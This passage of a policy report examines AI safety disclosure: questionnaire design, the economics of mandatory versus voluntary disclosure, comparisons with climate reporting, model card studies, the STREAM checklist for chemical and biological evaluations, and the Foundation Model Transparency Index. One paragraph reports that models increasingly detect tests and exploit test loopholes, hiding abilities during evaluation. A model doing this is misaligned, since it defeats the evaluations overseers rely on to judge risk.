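The field needs careful wording because a company could run an informal version of a test first and run the official one only if the informal version went well. It could also run the official test five times and publish only the best score. A better field would cover both cases: *Did you test this model for this risk before release, by any method? If so, list every test, with its date and result.* This field would take longer to fill in, and its designer would have to decide how small an experiment can be and still count as a test.

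None of this works if companies give false answers. A company with a terrible result could answer "no" and still pass for one that hadn't tested, and outsiders would struggle to prove it had lied. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that even an auditor hired by a company can't certify that the company has no test results, whereas a government can compel testimony under oath and demand documents. If they are right, the field would work better in a legally required report than in a voluntary questionnaire, where a company only attests that its answers are true.

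### Would companies stop testing?

The main objection to a duty to report results is that companies may respond by not looking for them. A company that has never measured a danger has nothing to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell, lawyer-economists at Stanford and Harvard, built a model to find out when this matters. In the model, each company can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. Consumers decide whether to buy based on what the company discloses or what they infer from its silence.

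More companies pay to investigate their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. They can keep quiet if the news is bad, and if they don't investigate, consumers suspect them of hiding something and buy less. A duty to disclose removes both incentives, because companies must report bad news and consumers can take silence as a sign that the company doesn't know.

In the worked example, with *q* at 0.9 and no field asking about testing, readers credit an untested company with 0.24. If the company runs the test, it has a 24% chance of a result below that, which it can hide at no loss, and a 76% chance of a better result, averaging 0.62, which it can publish. Testing therefore raises its standing by 0.29 on average. With the field in place, readers credit a company that answers "no" with 0.5, which is also what a company that runs the test can expect on average.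 The field therefore exposes hidden results but also removes the reward for testing.

Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could leave society better off, and couldn't find a simple condition for when each is better. Voluntary disclosure brings out good news that would otherwise never have come to light, but leaves consumers ignorant of the bad news. For risks that could injure many people, the bad news is presumably worth more than the extra good news.

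The model also leaves out the most obvious reason to test a product, which is to fix it. It assumes that companies can't change how much harm a product does, so they use what they learn only to set prices and inform buyers. Northgate, the invented chatbot company, fixed 11 faults because its testers had found them. A company that wants to fix its products will do some testing under any disclosure rule, but it may still avoid the tests that would reveal the problems hardest to fix and most embarrassing to report.

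Legal liability also changes the incentives. Polinsky and Shavell find that the disclosure rule makes no difference if a company must compensate customers for all harm, however careful it was. Customers don't need to know about risks if they will be fully compensated, and the company wants to know how much it is likely to owe. That result assumes the company can pay and covers only harm to customers, so we can't rely on it for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or harm people who never bought the product.

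One answer to the objection is to require the test itself. If a government could regulate testing perfectly, a duty to disclose the results would do no harm. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that it can, and give two examples from American safety rules. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider, and needn't test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but needn't test whether the smoke is poisonous. A required AI test would have similar gaps, and they would grow as models gained abilities that the test's designers hadn't considered.

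The other answer is for the form to show when a company has not tested, and to let readers judge that. In the worked example, readers had no reason to think badly of an untested company, because companies skipped the test at random. Real developers have some idea of how their products will perform before they test them. Polinsky and Shavell note that a decision not to investigate is then bad news, because the companies that expect poor results are the ones that avoid testing. If readers rated companies that answer "no" at 0.3 instead of 0.5, a typical company would gain 0.2 by testing, which would restore the incentive to test.

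Customers can strengthen that incentive by refusing to buy untested products, but only if the form names the test and distinguishes "not tested" from "not relevant". A form could combine the two answers by requiring a small core of tests and showing a yes or no for each of the others. The core would cover dangers that regulators already understand, and the other fields would show which tests each company chose not to run.

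### What environmental reports leave out

Investors seem to penalise silence about carbon emissions. In *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures*, Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz (2014) studied large American companies that CDP had asked for emissions data between 2006 and 2008. The median company that disclosed was worth about $2.3 billion more than the median company that didn't. After adjusting for companies' choice of whether to disclose, Matsumura and colleagues concluded that investors marked down every company for its emissions, and those that didn't disclose even further. The adjustment may have missed other differences between the two groups.

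Many companies stay silent despite that penalty. CDP asked 7,296 companies for environmental data in 2021, and 4,200, or 58%, didn't respond at first, according to Sustainable Investor, a news site. Investors then approached 1,317 of these companies directly, and 328 filled in at least one questionnaire. CDP (2023) reports that companies are more than twice as likely to respond when investors contact them. CDP runs this campaign, and investors may choose companies they expect to persuade, so the true effect could be smaller.

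Some companies fail to disclose for reasons other than hiding bad news. CDP lets companies answer its questionnaire without making the answers public, so researchers can study the two decisions separately. Ott, Schiemann and Günther (2017) did this in *Disentangling the determinants of the response and the publication decisions*, using 11,187 yearly observations of companies in 60 countries. A company's decision to answer depended on its financial resources and on whether it already had a certified environmental management system and published sustainability reports. Its decision to publish the answer depended on its environmental performance and its competitors. Cost therefore seems to explain much of the failure to respond, while the content of the answer matters more in the decision to publish.

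*Corporate Omissions* (Crippa, Berg and Rigobon, 2026) tries to estimate what companies that don't disclose their emissions would have reported. It covers about 8,300 American listed companies a year from 2012 to 2023, when the share disclosing their direct emissions rose from about 4% to 17%. Researchers usually assume that a company that doesn't disclose emits about as much as disclosing companies of the same size in the same industry. The study instead allowed for the possibility that a company's emissions affect whether it discloses them. It estimated that heavier emitters were less likely to disclose than companies of similar size and sector, and correcting for this raised the estimate of average emissions by 15–19%.

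The correction depends on an assumption that nobody can test directly, because the undisclosed emissions are unknown. To separate a company's emissions from its decision to disclose them, Crippa and colleagues assumed that, after accounting for company size and sector, the calendar year and the size of the American economy affect emissions but not disclosure. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a fourfold rise in the share of companies disclosing. They also checked their method against companies that began to disclose later, and it underestimated the heaviest emitters' emissions less than the usual approach did. The direction of the bias is plausible, but the exact percentages are less certain.

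Companies that do report can still choose which facts to include. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, developed a way to measure this for 4,750 companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental damage companies cause. For each company, they calculated:

selectivity = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of environmental damage those indicators represent

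In one example, a railway causes 27 kinds of pollution and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 account for only 51% of the damage, the railway's selectivity score is 0.81 − 0.51, or 0.30. The company looks open but has left out almost half of the damage. A negative score means a company disclosed the more damaging items and omitted minor ones.

The average score was −0.10, so the typical company wasn't selective by this measure. Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective than cleaner ones, and the difference was greater in countries with more environmental groups per person and stronger civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel argue that heavy polluters expect close scrutiny and fear being caught.

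Companies in industries such as steel and cement may get low selectivity scores because greenhouse gases account for most of their damage and are also the figure that companies are most used to publishing. A steelmaker that discloses only its greenhouse gases gets a low score without being especially frank. The measure also gives a score of zero to a company that discloses nothing, although the main results barely changed when Marquis and Toffel left those companies out. Their findings don't contradict those of Crippa and colleagues, because a heavy emitter may be less likely to publish figures at all, yet include the most important one when it does.

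TCFD's recommendations offer a closer parallel to AI questionnaires, because they cover a company's procedures as well as its figures. Their four categories are governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to find relevant sentences in six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that had endorsed TCFD. From 2017, when the recommendations were launched, to 2020, relevant disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote very little about strategy or metrics, the two categories from which an investor could judge how exposed they were.

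*Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022) concluded that companies chose to report mainly what mattered least. The pattern fits that conclusion, but ClimateBERT can't detect what a company knew and left out. Describing a committee is easier than estimating the cost of a flood, so some companies may have had no figures to leave out. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that never calculated its exposure from one that did and disliked the answer.

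Companies that endorsed the recommendations may even have made vaguer promises. In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a later version of the model to separate precise commitments from imprecise ones in 14,584 annual reports. In a summary for PRI, a network of investors, they report that support for TCFD led to more cheap talk. This doesn't necessarily contradict the drop in promotional language that Kim and colleagues found among TCFD adopters, because a promise can be vague without sounding promotional.

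France was an exception. It had required large financial institutions to report on climate risk since 2016, and by 2020 French companies disclosed much more overall, especially on strategy and metrics. One country's example can't show that the law was responsible, but it suggests that companies elsewhere could have said more.

AI questionnaires invite the same imbalance between procedures and results. An index like Marquis and Toffel's could in principle expose it, but there are no agreed estimates of the damage from each AI risk, so nobody can calculate the second half of the formula. The designer has to decide beforehand which few answers matter most and make them compulsory. Otherwise a company can complete 27 of 30 fields, and readers may not realise that the missing three mattered most.

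### When a company has good reason to withhold

Withholding some information protects the public. Northgate still had three open faults on release day, and publishing the exact wording that gets past its safeguards would help attackers before its engineers could respond. Details of a test can also be dangerous after the company has fixed its own product. If testers got a model to explain how to make a poison, a full account of the test would include the explanation. Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold information, since publishing how they trained a model gives competitors work that they paid for. Companies in other industries have similar concerns, and many that TCFD surveyed worried about having to disclose confidential information, according to InvestmentNews' *More companies embrace climate risk disclosure than actually do it*.

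A form has to allow for these cases, but a box marked "withheld" gives companies another way to hide bad results. Suppose 10% of companies have a genuine reason for secrecy that is unrelated to how good their results are. Because readers can't tell which ones they are, the earlier formula implies that the worst 24% of the other companies can tick "withheld" and be taken for them. The problem is worse for security, because responsible companies have the most reason to keep quiet about the most serious faults.

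A form's designer can limit how much bad news companies leave out by asking for the basic facts and the details separately, since a reason to withhold one is rarely a reason to withhold the other.

| Reason | What the company could withhold | What it could usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How to exploit a fault that is still open | The number of open faults, how serious they are and when it expects to fix them |
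| Misuse | Instructions, prompts and answers that would help someone cause harm | Which danger it tested for, who ran the test and whether the model passed |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and the exact mix of data | The version tested, the date and the results |

Northgate could therefore report three open faults, one of them serious, without describing any. Attackers would learn little from the number, since they already assume that a new chatbot has weaknesses. The middle row is harder because if a company discloses that its model failed a test on biological weapons, customers learn to be careful, but a would-be attacker also learns which model to use. In that case the company may have to give the result only to a regulator, who can also judge whether its reason for withholding the result from the public is genuine.

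Most reasons for secrecy are also temporary. Once Northgate has fixed a fault and customers have the new version, it no longer needs to conceal how the fault worked. A form could include this instruction: *If you are withholding this answer, state why, and when you will publish it or review the decision.* Readers could then check on that date whether the company had kept its word.

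## What do model cards and system cards leave out, and do better templates help?

Developers have published tens of thousands of model cards, compared with only a few dozen Hiroshima reports from companies, so the cards are much better evidence of what developers leave blank when nobody makes them answer. Researchers have also run small experiments on how people fill in the cards. System cards for the most powerful models are longer but follow no common template, so outsiders have written checklists to find what the cards omit.

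### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish one or two pages with every trained model. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. Researchers had recently found that commercial face recognition systems made a disproportionate number of errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no way to learn this in advance. The proposed card had nine headings:

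- **Model details:** who built the model, when, which version it is and where to send questions.
- **Intended use:** what the model is for, who should use it and what it isn't suited to.
- **Factors:** the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect its performance.
- **Metrics:** how the developer measured performance, and why that way.
- **Evaluation data:** what the developer tested the model on.
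- **Training data:** what the model learned from.
- **Quantitative analyses:** results for each group, and for combinations such as age and sex.
- **Ethical considerations.**
- **Caveats and recommendations.**

Separate results for each group were central to the proposal, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group, such as older women. But Mitchell and colleagues let developers adapt the headings, keep their training techniques secret and give only minimal information about training data. The two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. No heading deals specifically with dangerous abilities.

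### What developers leave blank

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, adopted the model card and encourages its users to write one. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 43% of the models (32,111) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

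| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built their models and seldom described the models' flaws. Popular models had fuller cards, but 89% of their limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model wasn't intended for commercial products. Such disclaimers protect the developer but don't tell users how the model fails. Only about half of the sections discussed limits of the training data, and about half discussed limits of the model itself.

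Calling a document a model card doesn't seem to improve it. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original model card proposal. Hugging Face displays every model's description under the label "Model Card" but doesn't check the contents. On average, those descriptions contained about as much information as descriptions on the code-sharing site GitHub that never mentioned model cards. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves, contained more, but their writers may have been more careful to begin with, so the format may not be the reason.

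Even with the fuller cards included, only 32% of the documents explained when not to use the model. About 35% mentioned ethics or bias, and fewer than 10% gave any measurement of an ethical problem. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but did not say whether this had worked.

Later studies found similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's design, computing needs and performance measures, but only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's workings. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 cards on whether developers had obtained their data and labour ethically, and found that most neglected the social and labour questions. How much a card disclosed depended mainly on the model's family, which suggests that developers reuse their own earlier cards.

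Developers can disclose less about a new model than about the previous one, even when they reuse a template. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that disclosure about early training fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. The Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 6 out of 24 for three releases, then 5, 4 and 3. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact also declined. Model cards don't alert readers to these declines because they don't show what was disclosed about the previous model. A template could display the previous model's answers beside the new ones, so that readers would notice a missing answer.

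### Experiments on filling in the card

Developers might write fuller cards if those cards brought more downloads. To test whether they do, a member of Liang's team who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each new card ran to about 600 words and took 40 minutes to write. The researchers compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models.

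Downloads of the 16 models in one batch rose by 29%, while those of the comparison models barely changed. Downloads of the 26 models in the other batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid the effect in the second group. But Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the comparison models too, so it doesn't explain the difference well. Even a reliable increase would show that users like fuller cards, but not that they reward developers for admitting faults.

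To test the form itself, Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that adds a model card to the program where data scientists write code. It displays the standard headings, explains each one, links to good examples and warns users about empty sections before they export the card. Sixteen people who had built and shared models took part, eight with the tool and eight without. All had just learned about the model card proposal. In two tasks of about 20 minutes each, they chose or built a model and improved a poor card that the researchers gave them.

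Three of the eight people with the tool wrote about ethics, for example by noting that the model used race as an input. The eight without it wrote mostly about the model's performance, and none wrote about ethics. But if three of the 16 people would have written about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would end up in the group with the tool. Because of a technical fault, one of the three got the tool only at the end of the second task. Without that person, the result is two out of seven against none out of eight, which would happen by chance one time in five.

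The tool didn't make the cards more accurate either. The researchers had planted three places where the card contradicted the code. The eight people with the tool made nine corrections between them, and the eight without it made ten. The headings may have prompted people to cover more subjects, but they didn't help them notice false statements.

Software that builds a model and writes part of its card had a clearer effect. Of the 639 Hugging Face cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that matched a template from such software. Without those 542, only 0.3% of all cards would have had the section. Software can fill in details that a computer can record, such as energy use, the number of test questions or the version tested, but it can't write an honest account of a model's weaknesses.

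These findings apply only partly to large companies. The people in Bhat's experiment worked alone, had no lawyers and had nothing to lose by mentioning race. A prompt can help writers who forgot a subject or didn't know it mattered. This also happens in large companies, where several teams contribute to one document under time pressure. But if a company has decided to omit a bad result, a template can only make the omission visible.

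*MERCI Cards* (2026) gives a small example of a template exposing an omission. The researchers designed a card with a space for the pass marks a developer sets before testing, then filled it in for their own AI system and had to admit they had set none. The system's average score was 0.92, but it would have failed two measures if the pass mark for each had been 0.80, which the average alone would not have shown. The researchers had designed the card themselves, though, and were presumably more willing than most companies to report an embarrassing blank.

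### A checklist for dangerous tests

The largest developers publish system cards that report tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a standard for reporting such tests after consulting 23 experts, including some at AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemical and biological weapons. The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

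- how the test relates to a real threat
- how its designers built and graded it
- how the testers drew out the model's abilities
- how the model performed
- how people or other models performed
- how the company interpreted the results

For each criterion, McCaslin and colleagues define a minimum, which earns half a point, and a fuller answer, which earns a whole point.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
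|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | The number of questions the model answered | If the company used only part of a test, its full length and how the company chose the questions |
| Human comparison | The average human score, or a similar summary | The margin of error, and any differences between the people's test and the model's |
| Drawing out abilities | A list of methods, such as prompts and tools | A detailed description, including limits on time and computing power |
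| Changing the conclusion | Which results would have led to a different conclusion | Whether the company recorded this publicly, or with a credible outsider, before testing |

A company can meet many of the minimums with a sentence that is true but hard to interpret, so McCaslin and colleagues consider a card adequate for outside scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies.

Two of their rules address problems with the Hiroshima reports. The information must be in the card itself, so a link earns no points. A company can also withhold a dangerous detail from the card without losing points if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for it in the card. Readers then know that the information exists and that someone outside the company has seen it.

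STREAM is stricter than some other proposals. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a safety checklist for models that anyone can download. The checklist has useful fields for the date of a test, the number of questions and who judged the answers, but it makes numerical evidence optional. A developer could tick a box such as "Refuses content facilitating child harm" after trying a handful of prompts.

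In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a company that ran a poor test and described it fully would get full marks. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe or that its tests were good, but experts could use the full description to see that a test was poor.

### What three system cards left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped create STREAM, used it to grade the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria in all, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Sixteen were at least partly met by at least one card for at least one test, including eight that were fully met. No card met the other seven.

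Reporting on individual tests was worse than those totals suggest. Google's best-reported tests at least partly met five of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's best met 11 of 23. OpenAI's reporting varied within one card, from eight of 22 criteria for one test to 11 of 20 for another.

Some omissions change how a reader would interpret the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should.

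A test score is also hard to interpret without the number of questions. Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. A model that answered 20 correctly would score 61%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Readers who saw only the percentage might mistake a small difference due to chance for a real difference between two models. Anthropic also gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or just recalling facts.

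None of the cards fully described elicitation, the testers' efforts to draw out the model's abilities. The same model may do much better with search tools, more time or several attempts. In an invented example from STREAM, a model scores 47% under standard conditions and 64% with extra tools, more computing power and the best of five attempts. Human experts average 62% in another of its examples, so the testing method could determine whether a model appears weaker or stronger than an expert.

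None of the companies stated clearly which results would have changed its conclusion about biological and chemical risk. Without a stated threshold, a company can call almost any score reassuring. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but didn't explain how the results would combine into a different risk level. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, it didn't explain how it reached that conclusion, even though o3 matched or beat experts on three of the four tests it reported. Stein-Perlman (2025) makes the same complaint about Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

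Readers also need to know who ran the tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

Reed and colleagues graded the cards against their own standard, and some of their judgments were subjective. To reduce the risk of bias, they had two people grade most tests separately and invited the companies to object. They chose three of the most detailed cards available, so other companies' cards were probably worse. All three came out before STREAM, so the scores show what companies left out without it. To learn whether STREAM improves reporting, researchers would have to grade the same companies' later cards and compare them with cards from companies that don't use it.

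### One criterion, three answers

One of STREAM's criteria covers the format of a test's answers, which changes the meaning of a result in OpenAI's card for o3. OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory experiments written by the research group SecureBio. The card described the format as multiple choice with a single correct answer. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better.

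SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling that hid the improvement, although that version also used a slightly different set of questions.

The entries below are invented, but use the real scores.

| Entry | Result under STREAM | What a reader would conclude |
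|---|---|---|
| "We tested o3 on difficult virology problems. It performed in line with our previous model." | Fails | The new model is no more dangerous |
| "o3 chose one answer from a list for each question. It scored 59%, the same as o1." | Meets the minimum | The models are equal on this version, which may be an easy one |
| "o3 chose one answer from a list. The test's designers recommend a harder version, in which it must find every correct answer. We used the easier one because it was ready before our release. It may not separate strong models, so equal scores don't show equal ability." | Full credit | The question of whether the new model is better remains open |

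OpenAI couldn't have written the last entry in April 2025 because SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, but it could have updated the card afterwards. In the same card, OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to another test, which it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions. So the company knew how to report such a change, and a checklist might have led it to do so more consistently.

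The complete entry is only about 30 words longer than the vague one and contains nothing that would help an attacker. But it makes the result less reassuring, which may be why a company would leave out the extra detail if it weren't required.

### Yesterday's risks and safety teams' time

A detailed template can become outdated quickly. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM when companies mostly argued that their models couldn't give dangerous help with biology. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have since said that their most powerful models might give such help. They now rely on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. For these companies, the most important question is how well the safeguards work, but most of STREAM is about what the model can do.

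STREAM's criteria cover which safeguards were active during a test and whether the testers tried to get around them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results both without safeguards, to show how much harm could follow if they fail, and with them, to show whether they work. That would be a sensible addition, but it wouldn't address red teaming, which STREAM's first version doesn't cover.

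Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A model might therefore hide an ability during testing that it would use after release. None of the 28 criteria covers whether the testers checked for this, so a company could meet them all and publish a precise score, with a margin of error, that is a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use.

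These are good reasons to revise the template, but not to abandon it. Whatever the risk, readers will still need to know the model version, the number of questions, the comparison group and the result that would have changed the decision. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard a first version and expect others to extend it to subjects such as hacking. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) uses a flexible standard instead of a fixed checklist, with different views of the information for different readers. This should adapt more easily to new risks, but it also makes it easier for a company to skip an awkward field.

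A more practical objection is that filling in the template takes staff time. Five of STREAM's criteria apply once to the whole card, and up to 18 apply to each test. A card with six tests could need up to 113 entries, written by people who may also be trying to finish the tests before a release date. Other bodies are adding their own guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, ISED, advises evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its methods. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reported that an international network had reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests, and NIST's AI centre has published draft best practices. If these bodies use different definitions, companies will have to describe the same test several times.

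McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work for companies. Companies can describe their standard methods once, and a three-page template supplies sentences with gaps to fill in. The researchers wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They hope the template will even save time, but they haven't measured this. Staff who ran a test should already know how many questions it had and which version of the model they used. They can copy other facts, such as experts' scores, from the paper that introduced the test.

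Some criteria take work to meet. A company has to predict how much users will improve the model's performance over the next three to six months, and decide which results would have raised its risk rating. A team short of time could start by setting the threshold for a higher rating, since it needs one to make the release decision anyway. If the company hires outside evaluators, they can fill in the parts about how they built the test. The template also includes a field for how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which would let readers see whether the team was rushed.

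## Do scores and rankings make companies disclose more?

A template's designers can also score the answers and publish a ranking. Rishi Bommasani, who helped create the Transparency Index, hoped that companies would become more transparent once they saw how they compared with competitors, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The Index has since led cooperative companies to disclose facts they had never published. But fewer companies now cooperate, and a high score doesn't show that a company was open about its most serious risks.

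### How a company earns a point

The 2025 Index has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model itself (including its risks), and 36 on how people use it. Indicator 48, on risk testing, shows how a company earns or misses a point. IBM's and Google's answers come from Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* and *Google Transparency Report*.

| Part of indicator 48 | Content |
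|---|---|
| Definition | Whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed the results at release |
| Notes | The company must give precise figures for most of the risks it listed under indicator 47 |
| Sample answer | Success rates for attacks on an invented model, from 1% for harassment to 12% for bioweapon design |
| IBM's answer (1 point) | Scores of 0.81 to 0.87 for seven risks, including deception, discrimination and leaks of personal information |
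| Google's answer (no point) | A list of areas it tested, references to its model card and technical report, and a statement that failures were mostly false positives or "not egregious" |

Readers can't compare Google's reassuring statement with anything. IBM's figures are more useful, but they come from a test that IBM's own researchers had published. They are also for a Granite 3.0 model, while the Index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it scored.

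A bigger problem is that each company chooses which risks to list. IBM's list doesn't name weapons or cyberattacks. Google's includes both, along with the risk of a model deceiving its developers. A company with a longer list has to publish more results to earn the point for indicator 48, so a short list of mild risks makes the point easier to earn.

Indicator 50, on outside testing before release, has a better design. A company earns the point if it names its testers and discloses the terms and any payments, or if it states that no outsider tested the model. This separates companies that did no outside testing from those that prefer not to discuss it. IBM named two security firms it had paid. It also disclosed that the operators of two public leaderboards send it their results privately and that it can choose not to have them published, the kind of detail companies rarely volunteer in free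 text.

For the 2025 Index, two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, according to Wan and colleagues. Narrow yes-or-no decisions seem to prevent much of the disagreement seen in ESG ratings. The Stanford centre behind the Index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM got the highest score. But the researchers publish every answer with the reason for its score, so outsiders can look for signs of favouritism.

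### Why the averages rose and fell

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the answers | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and researchers for the other six | Revised 100 | 41 | 95 |

In 2023, researchers searched for public information about each company, scored it and let the company challenge the result. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) repeated the exercise six months later with the same indicators, but had the companies write the reports. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) shows that the form included a field for whether each disclosure was new.

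On average, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point, so without that information the 2024 average would have been at least 41. New disclosures therefore account for most of the 21-point rise. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. Other disclosures were easy to make, such as statements that companies had used no human labour to create training data.

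The rest of the rise doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more open. The group of companies had changed, and the researchers had probably missed some public information in 2023 that a company writing its own report would know where to find. In 2025, they had an AI agent do the same search for six companies. The agent missed some information that the researchers had found, but it also found relevant information that they had overlooked, on an average of 13 indicators per company.

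The 2025 drop is even harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities with a phrase as vague as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A few became easier to meet. A company that doesn't know how much energy its cloud supplier used can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier.

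Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Their scores average only 21.5. Most of the fall in the average score disappears when the comparison includes only companies scored in both years.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | About 55 | 49 |
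| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | About 55 | 54 |

Those seven companies averaged about the same score as before on a harder test, which might mean that they had become more open overall. But the changes varied widely between companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The other five lost points, including Meta, which lost 29.

The decline in openness is clearest in individual answers. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to train its model. In 2025 it gave neither figure for its newer model and instead mentioned its suppliers' sustainability programmes. It still finished third, with 66 points. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025.

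There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. If scores rise in the next one, the cause may be EU law rather than the ranking. The EU now requires a public summary of training data, so Wan and colleagues expect companies to disclose more about it, and they matched their 2025 indicators to the categories in the EU's template.

### What companies disclosed about risk in 2025

Companies were much more willing to publish evidence of what their models could do than evidence of the harm they might cause.

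| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlapped with its capability tests | 0 |

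Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the gap. Good capability results attract customers, while poor risk results could help people sue the company. Outsiders can't check most of the results that companies do publish, because they don't have the code and exact questions used in the tests.

The last row matters because a model trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers, and its score would then overstate its ability. Neither IBM nor Google earned the point. IBM admitted that it hadn't measured the overlap between its training data and the test questions. Google described how it removes test questions from its training data but didn't say how much overlap remained.

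The scores can also make disclosure look better than it was. Wan and colleagues list Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI as the only companies that disclosed how well their safeguards worked. But IBM had written that it didn't measure risk before adding its safeguards, because the unfinished model wasn't suited to the tests. The researchers accepted this explanation and gave IBM the point. It is reasonable to reward companies for admitting that they didn't measure something, since that gives them less reason to hide it. But readers who see only the point will assume that IBM published results.

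### The form or the company?

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers compiled. The form could explain the gap, because it lets companies publish facts that outsiders can't find, such as how they organise their staff. But companies that agree to fill in the form may already be more open than the others.

To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators for things that are public if they exist at all, such as terms of use or a model that anyone can download. Researchers can find these without the company's help, so filling in the form should not affect a company's score. Yet companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, compared with 3.5 for the others.

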